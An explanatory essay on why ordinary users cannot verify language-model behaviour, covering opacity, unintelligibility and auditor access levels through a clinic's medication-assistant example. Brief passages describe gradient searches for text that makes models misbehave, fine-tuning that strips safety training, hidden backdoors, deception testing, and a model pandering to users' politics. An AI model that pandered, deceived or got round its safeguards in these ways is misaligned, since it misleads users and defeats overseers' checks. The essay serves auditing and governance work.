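# Why most users cannot check what a language model will do, and who can check it for them

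## What it means to check a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to draft letters and write software, and to ask about contracts, symptoms and medication, where a wrong answer can harm them. Few users can confidently predict how a model will answer them in the future or how it will answer someone else.

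A small clinic might consider using an AI assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Its staff are two doctors, a nurse, and a part-time pharmacist, none of whom has a background in machine learning. They would like to check the assistant before patients start using it, but what that would involve is less obvious than it sounds.

### How a model produces text

A language model's core is a very long list of numbers called weights. The model's behaviour "lives in billions of learned numbers", according to Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026). Software, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers during training. It feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares the model's predictions with what really came next, and adjusts the weights a little after each mistake. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised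 chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Further training then rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others.

The prompt is the text given to the finished model. The model uses the prompt and its weights to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to restoring an AI assistant's torn-off reply in a film script, one word at a time, with a machine that can suggest a sensible next word. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning in this way before answering.

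The software usually picks each word partly by chance, which engineers call sampling. In an invented example, a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the model gives "No" a probability of 90% as the first word of its reply and "Yes" 10%. The software draws at random using those probabilities, so about one reply in ten would start with "Yes". A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 1 the split stays at 90 to 10, at 0.5 it becomes about 99 to 1, and at 2 it becomes 75 to 25. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the likeliest word every time, at least in theory. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, cite reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varying answers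 even at temperature zero, and note that the chat website for those models did not offer the setting.

A patient's question is rarely the whole prompt. The company that provides the model usually puts its own instructions before the question, and a business that builds a product on the model adds more. These standing instructions are called the system prompt. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), and some instruct the model to refuse if a user asks to see them. Anthropic publishes some of its own. For each current model, its page *System prompts* gives one version of the core instructions, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the versions used in other chats.

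A product also includes search tools, memory, filters, and documents that it pastes into the prompt. The prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model are called its harness. The safety report therefore distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. People who try out ChatGPT are testing that whole system.

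People can use a language model in three ways. The most familiar is a chat product on a website or in an app. Software firms more often use a programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send text to the provider's computers and get text back, with some control over settings such as temperature. People can also download the weights and run the model on their own machines if it is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer lets anyone do this. The choice matters a lot for checking because people who hold the weights decide when the model changes, unlike people who use a website.

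### Who the users are

In the clinic's case, the developer is a small software firm that has built the assistant on a large company's model, which it reaches through a programming interface. The firm writes the system prompt, chooses which medicine leaflets the assistant can draw on, and could switch to another model. The clinic is the deployer, which decides whether patients get the assistant and will receive their complaints if something goes wrong. The patient who types a question is a user in the narrow sense. Some of the people with the most at stake never use the assistant, such as a toddler whose father asks it how much paracetamol to give her.

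People call most of these parties "users" of the model, but they control different things. According to Newsroom America's summary of OpenAI's rules, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and the person chatting directs the work within the limits set by both. *Position is Power* (2025) adds that instructions from the company or developers can override the person's requests, and that the person mostly cannot see these conflicts.

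*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that each party in such a supply chain generally sees only the part it manages. The software firm knows its own system prompt but may not know the provider's. The clinic may know neither. The patient sees only a chat window, and the toddler does not see the system at all.

### An answer, a behaviour, an identity

The clinic might want to check that a particular answer is right, that the assistant will behave acceptably with patients in future, or that the model in use is the one the software firm described. Each of these checks needs a different kind of evidence.

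Checking an answer takes no knowledge of language models. The pharmacist can check the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin against a standard reference in a minute. If she could read every answer before the patient did, the clinic would hardly need to know how the model works. But much of the assistant's appeal is that it replies at eleven at night, when she is at home. So the clinic needs to know the model's behaviour, meaning what it would do across the range of inputs it may receive.

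Trying out a few questions is not a good way to check a language model, because it calculates a new set of probabilities for each new prompt and then draws from them. The method would be fair if the model looked its answers up in a database, where anyone who looked up the same entry would get the same answer tomorrow as today. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a Searchlight Institute survey of Americans in which 45% thought that a chatbot finds the exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought that it follows a script. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it predicts likely words from learned patterns.

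Suppose the pharmacist types "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and gets a correct warning. That night a patient types "back is killing me, is nurofen ok, im on the thinner ones". The patient is asking the same medical question, but in almost entirely different words, with a brand name and without saying which blood thinner. The pharmacist's test gives her some reason to expect a good reply to the patient, but she has not seen that reply or anything very close to it.

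In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question's wording affects models' answers. They reworded questions on facts and mathematics, ran automated checks that each version still asked for the same thing, and put all the versions to 13 models with random sampling turned off. Average scores changed little. On one set of factual questions, for example, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across the different wordings. Yet the two results differed on 14% of those questions, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. On 30% of the questions, the versions produced a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer. The models tested are now old. Larger models and models that reason at length were more consistent, but their results still varied with wording.

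Newer models also show a gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly, four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. That figure is not a forecast for the clinic, because the researchers had picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading pictures.

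Getting the same answer every time is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, a small open-weight model, chose the same wrong option under all five phrasings for 77 of 200 medical exam questions. A pharmacist who checked the model's answer to one of those 77 questions by asking it five ways would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

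Patients sometimes leave out information that a safe answer depends on. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) uses the scenario of a 23-year-old woman who asks whether retinoid treatment for acne is safe to show how a model might help her redraft the question to include the key safety information. Retinoids can cause serious birth defects, so a reply that never mentions pregnancy could be accurate in every sentence and still be dangerous for her. For the clinic, acceptable behaviour therefore includes asking the patient for missing safety information, and checking the assistant's answers to complete questions would not show whether it does this.

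Checking a model also includes checking its identity, because whatever the clinic learns about behaviour is about particular weights in a particular harness, and either can change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired one of the models they had used to select questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and routed its traffic to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a provider can replace the model behind a website without users noticing, which also changes the quality of any product built on it. Comparing a few saved answers with new ones would not settle whether the model has changed, because the same model can answer differently on two occasions and two models can give the same answer. Knowing the model's identity would not show that the model is good, but it would tell the clinic whether last month's evidence still applies.

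### What the clinic needs to know, and what it can see

Before it lets patients loose on the assistant, the clinic would want reasonable answers to questions like these:

- Does it give correct information about the medicines that this clinic prescribes, from sources that are up to date?
- Does it ask about pregnancy, kidney disease or other medicines when the answer depends on them?
- Does it send someone with chest pain to an emergency department, even if the question was about antacids?
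- Does it cope with patients who misspell drug names, or who write in a language other than English? (The safety report notes that performance tends to decline in languages with less training data.)
- Will all this still hold after the next update, and will anyone tell the clinic that there has been one?

The clinic can see a chat window, the software firm's brochure, whatever the model's provider has published, and the replies to any questions its staff try. It has no access to the weights or the provider's unpublished instructions, and it can read the firm's system prompt only if the firm agrees to show it.

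A rheumatology project suggests how much a group with far more resources than most users can check. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots for patients that drew on uploaded medical guidelines, and evaluates 6,291 of their answers. A language model rated 79.1% of the answers as correct, 14.9% as partially correct, and 6.0% as incorrect in ways that could cause harm. These ratings call for some caution, because on a separate measure, how closely the answers followed the guidelines, the model's ratings agreed only weakly with physicians' assessments. One chatbot wrongly stated that no drug of a certain class was approved for a form of spinal arthritis, because the guideline it used was out of date. Better weights would not necessarily have fixed that error, since the fault was in the harness.

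The clinic could more easily run a test like the one in *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, which put 33 questions to five chatbots. Three of the chatbots gave exactly one unsafe answer each. For each of those three, a clinic with time to ask only 11 of the questions, picked at random, would have had a two in three chance of missing the unsafe answer.

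### The argument for depending on others

The clinic's position is a fairly ordinary one, and an argument about users in general follows from it:

1. A person can learn what a model will do by reading its internals, by testing it, or by relying on someone who has done either.
2. Most users cannot read a model's internals well enough to learn much about its behaviour.
3. Most users cannot test a model thoroughly enough, given what is at stake for them.
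4. So most users who need to know how a model will behave depend on somebody else's check.

A user can also read what a provider has published about how its model should behave, but this is better seen as a way of relying on the provider. OpenAI, for example, maintains a document called the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as its "public description of how we want our models to behave". But a company can be sincere about what it wants and still train a model that does something else. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but a user who cannot see those messages has to trust that promise. The value of published intentions as evidence depends on what the provider has done to find out whether its model behaves as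 intended.

The premise about internals covers two obstacles. A provider may withhold the weights, or a user may have them but be unable to interpret them. Releasing the weights removes only the first obstacle. The safety report says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" in general, so even experts may not be able to explain them fully to a user.

The premise about testing is the easiest to dispute. The clinic's pharmacist knows what her patients ask and can judge the answers better than most AI engineers could. Her tests might be enough for some purposes, and someone who wants film recommendations can try five and decide. How much testing is enough depends on the harm a bad answer could do and whether anyone would catch it in time.

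Even if all the premises hold, it follows only that users depend on somebody else's check, not that anyone has carried out the check they need. Kelly and colleagues reasonably ran their tests with no system prompt and no tools, because they wanted to measure the models themselves. The clinic's patients would be talking to a model that had been given a software firm's instructions and a folder of medicine leaflets, and quite possibly nobody outside that firm has ever tested the combination.

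## Opacity and unintelligibility

The clinic's staff could fail to learn about their assistant in two different ways. The software firm might refuse to show them the assistant's system prompt, which any of them could read in ten minutes. Or the model's provider might send them all of the model's weights, but they wouldn't be able to work out what those numbers meant for their patients.

A system is opaque to a person when relevant information about it is unavailable to her, usually because somebody is withholding it. It is unintelligible to her when she could not understand it even if she had all the information. Both conditions depend on who the person is. The system prompt is opaque to the clinic but not to the firm that wrote it, and the pharmacist's reference book on drug interactions would be unintelligible to many of her patients.

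*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adopts a modest test of understanding from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which a person understands a model if she can work out in her head what it would do with a given input. She may be able to do this for every input or only for some. Selbst and Barocas admit that the test leaves out why the model behaves as it does, but they treat it as the least that any fuller understanding would require. This ability is also close to what the clinic wants, which is to know how the assistant will respond to questions nobody has asked it yet.

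### One word for both

Much of the literature calls both conditions "opacity". Selbst and Barocas complained that writers on algorithms used words like "secret", "opaque" and "black box" more or less interchangeably. They thought "opacity" fitted best where people know that a system exists but cannot see how it works. Usage is still inconsistent. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where models' training data comes from, calls models with open weights transparent and models with closed weights opaque. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military systems, counts virtually every system trained on a large dataset as opaque, partly because of its size and partly because it forms its own patterns from the data. An open-weight language model is therefore transparent according to the first paper and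 opaque according to the second, though the papers may differ only in how they use the words.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) did a lot to separate the meanings. Burrell finds three sources of opacity in the wide sense. Companies and institutions keep their systems secret. Most people cannot read code. And machine learning produces systems whose scale and character do not suit human reasoning, even that of experts. She attributes the third to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way people think and interpret meaning. In other words, training adjusts the weights without favouring quantities that people have names for.

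Secrecy is opacity in the narrow sense. Technical illiteracy makes a system unintelligible to people without training, while scale makes it unintelligible even to experts. A programming course would help a clinic's nurse read a software firm's code, but even her teacher could not make sense of a language model's weights. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, and "standard" opacity, which affects experts too.

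Selbst and Barocas build on Burrell's list and add nonintuitiveness, a problem distinct from opacity and unintelligibility. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to grasp in practice, and nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but cannot give a sensible explanation of why it holds. Suppose an analyst found that the clinic's assistant recommends seeing a doctor more often when a message contains no capital letters. The pharmacist could understand that rule and use it to predict replies, but still not know whether to accept it. Selbst and Barocas suggest that people in her position look at records of how the developers built the model and what choices they made, because studying the rule further will not justify it.

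### Knowing every step

Philosophers have mostly worked from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for knowing whether and why the result holds. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. The firm's system prompt might be epistemically opaque to the clinic on Monday but not on Tuesday, if the firm emails it over. The calculation behind one of the assistant's replies is a much better candidate for essential opacity.

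A very small language model might have a billion weights and use each of them about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. Someone who did one of these operations every second, without sleeping, would need about 63 years to finish a single token. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) interprets Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical limit of time, money and computing power rather than a logical one. Schliesser applies the idea to language models in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026). He says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and doubts that they always could afterwards.

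Humphreys's definition covers both withheld information and more information than X can manage, since X does not know the elements in either case. It also leaves open what counts as an element. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that a person can fairly easily know about all the elements if they are large chunks of the process, and that it is doubtful every element is relevant if they are single additions. With a language model, one could treat each token as a step, and anyone who had read the reply would then know the result of every step.

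Beisbart also imagines a "super-scientist Susan", who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. He argues that she may still not understand the result, because she may not grasp how the steps connect or know what would have happened if something had been different. Removing opacity may therefore not make a result intelligible. Suppose Susan had checked all two billion operations behind the word "No" in a small model's reply about ibuprofen and warfarin, and found no mistakes. She might still not know whether the reply would have begun with "No" if the patient had written "the thinner ones".

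Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and untrained users aside and considers only what baffles skilled people. She separates three things that they might know:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
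- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

People can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Engineers know how training works, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine learning course often have to program its central procedure themselves. Creel adds that engineers with the weights and the input could trace the calculation through at least a smaller network from start to finish. But they would lack functional transparency, because they would not know how the rules the network has learned produce its answer.

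Run transparency would still be useful. A log of the documents the rheumatology chatbot used for each answer would have made its out-of-date guideline much easier to spot, even if no one understood the model.

### Some hard cases

A system can be opaque, unintelligible, both or neither. This grid shows where some examples fall for the clinic's pharmacist:

| | She could understand it | She could not understand it |
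|---|---|---|
| **She has the information** | The medicine leaflets | The weights of an open-weight model |
| **She lacks the information** | A secret list of blocked drug names | The weights of a closed commercial model |

Suppose the software firm has added a filter that refuses any message containing one of forty drug names. The pharmacist cannot predict the refusals while the firm keeps the list secret, but once she has it she can predict all of them, including the refusal of a harmless question about how to return unused morphine.

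The system prompt, like the filter's list, is a short set of rules in English. Ordinary software applies the filter's list exactly, but the system prompt is more text for the model to calculate with. If the pharmacist reads the line "Always ask about pregnancy before discussing retinoids", she understands what the firm wanted but cannot tell how often the assistant will do it.

A user can inspect the weights of an open-weight model without being able to understand how it works. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the weights can write down the whole formula. But people generally cannot tell from the formula how its parts combine to produce an answer. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2026) gives the example of a value of 0.42 at neuron 456, which does not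 stand for anything a person could name. Humphreys called this sort of problem "representational opacity", according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). A developer can also release the weights but keep the training data private, so an open-weight model may still be partly opaque.

A closed commercial model is usually both opaque and unintelligible to its users, who may easily mistake the opacity for the whole problem. The provider's own engineers have the weights, so the model is not opaque to them, but it is still unintelligible. No provider can make its model intelligible yet, but a provider could remove some of the opacity now if it chose to. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that some programming interfaces return the probability of each token along with the text, and that leaving the probabilities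 out is a design choice rather than a technical necessity.

Documents that anyone can read but only a specialist can use, such as a provider's published test results, are the hardest to classify. The clinic's doctors can read every figure in a table of scores, but they cannot tell whether 91% should reassure them unless they know what the tests involved and how much the scores vary from run to run. The table therefore belongs in the same square as the open-weight model for the doctors, but with the leaflets for a statistician.

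Besides using the grid, we therefore need to ask whether anybody understands the system. Readers of Schliesser's essay disagreed about how much this matters. One asked whether cars and refrigerators were opaque too, since he had no idea how his worked. Another replied that an owner's ignorance was irrelevant if experts could trace the fault when the machine broke. Schliesser answered that it depends on who is responsible. For the clinic, users' ignorance and experts' ignorance both matter, but they call for different responses. If a statistician understands the table, the doctors can learn from her or ask her what it means, but they have no such expert to ask about the weights.

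### What disclosure can do

It is tempting to think that publishing enough information about a system would solve most of these problems. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), note that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. The case against this can be set out in steps:

1. Disclosure gives a person information about a system that she lacked.
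2. A system is opaque to her only so far as she lacks relevant information about it.
3. So full enough disclosure cures opacity.
4. A system is unintelligible to her if she could not understand it even with all the information.
5. So disclosure does not, by itself, cure unintelligibility.
6. Language models are unintelligible to most users.
7. So most users would still not understand a language model if its developer disclosed everything about it.

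Steps 1 to 5 follow more or less from the definitions, although step 3 holds only if the information exists. If nobody has tested the assistant in Portuguese, the firm has no results to disclose. Step 6 is a claim about the world, and better tools or better-informed users could make it false.

Disclosure can stop helping well before a system reaches the size of a language model. Selbst and Barocas describe an old American credit-scoring system that awarded points for time spent at the same address. Applicants got 39 points for less than six months, 30 for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for the next two years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can read these rules, but a person who had to combine several sets of them would struggle to work out her own score, let alone how to improve it. A complete explanation would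 probably overwhelm her, and shortening it would leave something out. The Federal Reserve Board advised lenders that giving more than four reasons for a refusal was unlikely to help the applicant.

Disclosure can still benefit people who cannot use it themselves. If the firm published its test results, a hospital pharmacist might read them and warn the clinic that nobody had tested the assistant on questions about children. The warning would help the clinic even if it understood the model no better. The public's inability to understand the results is therefore a poor excuse for keeping them secret, though this does not refute the argument, which is about what each user can understand. But the pharmacist can pass on only what she understands herself, and the clinic has to decide whether to believe her.

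Unintelligibility also comes in degrees and may decrease. Beisbart defines opacity, in the wide sense, as how difficult it is to know and understand why a result arose, so people can reduce it without eliminating it. Interpretability researchers are trying to do this for language models, with partial success so far, and much of their work requires access to the weights. Disclosure to them now might therefore make models more intelligible to everyone later, so step 5 holds only because it includes the words "by itself".

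A more damaging objection is that users may not need to understand a model's internals. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand a system at a higher level, through its design goals, inputs and outcomes. Demichelis argues that a useful explanation has to contain less than the thing it explains, and cites Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicted, which later generations found useless. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a record of every molecule's movements in a glass of water would not show anyone how to recognise its temperature. Yet a cook with a thermometer can predict quite well when water will boil without knowing anything about its molecules.

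I think Kroll is right about what a clinic needs.

A reliable statement such as "the assistant asks about pregnancy whenever a drug is dangerous in pregnancy" would let users predict what the assistant will do without knowing which weights were responsible. Temperature is a coarse description of this kind, but it is useful because people have measured it for centuries and know what it predicts. Publishing a model's internals, or its designers' goals, does not supply a coarse description that anyone can trust in the same way. "It predicts likely words" is true but too vague to settle whether the assistant will ask about pregnancy when a user asks about retinoids. The statement about pregnancy is precise enough, but someone would have to test it. The possibility of using coarse descriptions weakens the case for understanding the internals, but it does not make disclosure more useful.

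A user could also run the model again with a different question, without trying to understand it. Beisbart considers this option for climate simulations and replies that each extra run takes a lot of computing time and that scientists often learn only rough tendencies from the results. His point about computing time matters little for language models, which can answer in seconds. But a clinic that did this would be testing the assistant, which it could do through the chat window without anyone disclosing anything.

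### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

The clinic can use these distinctions to decide what to ask for. If the firm is withholding something the staff could understand, the clinic can ask the firm to disclose it. The firm could show the staff the system prompt, the filter's list, and a log of the leaflets behind each answer. This would probably take the firm little effort. The clinic has the most leverage to ask before it signs a contract.

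Training users helps when the information is available and other people already understand it. The pharmacist could learn enough about testing to read a table of scores critically, and that skill might be useful for other products too. Studying the model's weights would not be a good use of her time, because no course could teach her to predict the assistant's replies from them. That requires further research, which a small clinic can do little to speed up.

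Delegation, or having someone else check the model, is often the quickest remedy for missing skill. It sometimes overcomes secrecy too, because a firm that will not show its system prompt to customers may show it to an inspector who promises confidentiality. An inspector cannot explain weights that nobody understands, but she may be able to test the assistant far more thoroughly than the clinic could. The clinic's staff would then need some reason to trust her.

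A clinic could waste a lot of money by mistaking one obstacle for another. Suppose the doctors get fed up with the provider's secrecy, switch to an open-weight model, and pay someone to run it on a computer in the back office. The provider could no longer change the model without their knowledge, but they would be no better at predicting its reply to the patient on "the thinner ones".

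## Who is given access to what

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights. With a closed model, what a person can inspect depends on who they are and what the provider has agreed to. The provider's engineers can inspect the weights, an outside inspector may get a special version of the model for a few days, and the clinic's pharmacist can only use the chat window.

### Four kinds of access

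In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access by what an inspector can reach. With black-box access, she can only send inputs of her choice and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token or the activity of some of the model's artificial neurons. White-box access gives her the whole model, including its weights, its internal activity and its gradients (numbers that show how a small change in the model or its input would change the result). It also lets her retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results and help from the developer's staff. An inspector can have either white-box or outside-the-box access without the other.

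Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics, an example that Casper and colleagues use. With black-box access, she can tell the model that she is a conservative, then that she is a liberal, and compare the answers, but she learns only about the conversations she tries. With white-box access, she can also train a small program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no such program could do it, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on, which would be stronger evidence than many matching answers. But her program's failure might only show that the program was poor, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

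White-box access also helps with failures that nobody would think to look for. An inspector can use gradients to search for text that makes the model misbehave, which often looks like gibberish to a person. Fine-tuning can reveal what the model could do if it didn't refuse, because retraining on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training. An inspector who can examine a product's components separately can also tell which one is at fault. If the clinic's assistant refuses a question about returning unused morphine, someone using only the chat window cannot tell whether the model refused or the software firm's filter blocked the question.

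Outside-the-box access helps an inspector decide where to look. If the firm's records show that nobody tested the assistant on children's doses, she can start there. Training data is useful too. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse-related material in widely used datasets after others had overlooked it.

Papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from ordinary grey-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. A reader of an inspector's report therefore needs a list of what the inspector could do.

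### The chat user and the paying developer

A person at a chat window types something and reads the reply, but an auditor's black-box access can include much more. Charnock and colleagues include access to versions of the model from different stages of training, a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, the model's unedited reasoning, and the ability to switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs.

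A chat user usually has none of these, and her access falls short in more ordinary ways as well:

- The provider can replace the model without telling her, so questions she asks over a fortnight may go to two different models.
- The provider's hidden instructions precede her message. She chooses only part of the input, and cannot test the model without the rest.
- She may see a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. The full text can help an inspector distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that is declining to.
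- Usage limits may stop her from repeating a question often enough to measure how often the answer goes wrong.
- Trying to draw out dangerous answers may break the provider's terms of use, and the provider can close her account.

The chat user can still check individual answers, and unlike an auditor with a special version of the model, she sees exactly what a patient would see. Testing a helpful-only model is the right way to learn the worst a model could do, but its answers would be a poor guide to what the clinic's patients will read.

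The software firm, as a paying developer, has more access than an ordinary user. Through the programming interface, it can send thousands of questions automatically, with and without the line about pregnancy and retinoids in its system prompt, and measure how the answers differ. Some interfaces also return token probabilities or allow fine-tuning, which gives the firm limited grey-box access. The firm is still subject to the provider's filters and cannot see any training details the provider withholds.

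For the clinic, the firm's level of access is probably the most useful. A test account from the firm would let the pharmacist run a long list of questions on the combination of model, instructions and leaflets that her patients would use. The model's provider could give her much deeper access to the model but could not show her that combination.

### Researchers and hired evaluators

Some developers run programmes that let outside researchers test their models. OpenAI, for example, has had a Red-Teaming Network, whose members try to make its models misbehave. According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known arrangements of this kind offered black-box access and limited documentation as of early 2024. Companies have sometimes given more access. Charnock and colleagues mention past arrangements for fine-tuning models and for viewing token probabilities.

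In Europe, researchers may also benefit from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. Model providers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose large-scale risks, signatories commit to giving "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release. The access covers the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. A provider can skip this if the model counts as at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

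Signatories to the Code also promise not to sue these evaluators, cut off their access or otherwise retaliate by legal or technical means for testing or publishing. The promise has conditions that a careful researcher could meet. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. The promise applies to evaluators with this kind of access, so a pharmacist who tests the assistant from her own account should not count on it.

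Hired evaluators often get in before release, when their findings can still affect whether the company goes ahead. Charnock and colleagues separate three things that such an evaluator needs, namely access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels:

| | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards and unedited reasoning | The system prompt, topics left out of the training data, details of safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
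| **AL2** | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling, and the responses of safety filters | Adds the company's test methods and the configuration of tools | At least 20 business days |
| **AL3** | Adds internal activity, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Companies have most obviously fallen short of the table in the time they give evaluators. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had at most about a quarter of the time in the table to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues give the figure as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually cannot design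 new tests or repeat the ones that fail. Over 20 business days, however, a company may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing something different from what it releases.

The information a company provides can be too limited to check. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than no information, but METR would have needed to see the results to confirm it.

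A company that gives evaluators more of one kind of access can partly make up for giving them less of another. For instance, token probabilities save an evaluator time because they give more precise results from fewer samples. But this has limits. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, would be very hard to find from outside, even for someone who had read every document. And an evaluator with only five days could make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

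### Public bodies and employees

Government institutes have had some of the best outside access so far. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK's institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design, known weaknesses and scores. An inspector with this access can attack the filters directly and see whether a filter caught something easily or nearly missed it.

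Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that public bodies should carry out the most sensitive grey-box and white-box tests themselves, and that private firms could do most black-box testing under public oversight. They looked at nine auditing regimes in other industries. In aviation, where failures can kill bystanders and the evidence is sensitive, public bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. This is a reasonable guide to how the testing might be divided, though the study did not measure whether any of these regimes worked.

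Employees have the most access. Those with the right permissions can use the weights, the training data and the full record of internal tests, and can ask a colleague why the team dropped a particular safeguard. They can do every check described so far, although even they cannot understand the weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. That leaves a large gap between employees' access and everyone else's. Embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside a developer, are one attempt to narrow it.

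The people with the deepest access mostly look for different things than the clinic does. The American institute's mandate, for example, has focused on national security since 2025. An inspector with every level of access could spend a month testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks and learn nothing about whether it asks patients if they are pregnant.

### Whether black-box access is enough

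The title of Casper and colleagues' paper answers this for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. An audit should establish how the particular system that people will use behaves.
2. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the rest of the training process. The same is true of a training procedure or a model's design without its weights.
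3. So evidence about any of these cannot settle how the particular system behaves.
4. Access to the trained model can provide direct evidence of its behaviour, and black-box access is the weakest form of this.
5. So an auditor needs at least black-box access.

Documents about a product seem to be a poor substitute for a chance to try it. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

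They also think black-box access has advantages. It reveals relatively little about how the system works, and it lets an auditor try situations that have not come up yet. The same tests work on different models, so the pharmacist could put 200 questions to each of three competing assistants and repeat them after every update, without knowing how any of them was built. The tests are also easy to repeat, whereas an auditor who wanted to test a company's human recruiters this way would have to gather them all in a room, and they might behave better than usual because she was watching.

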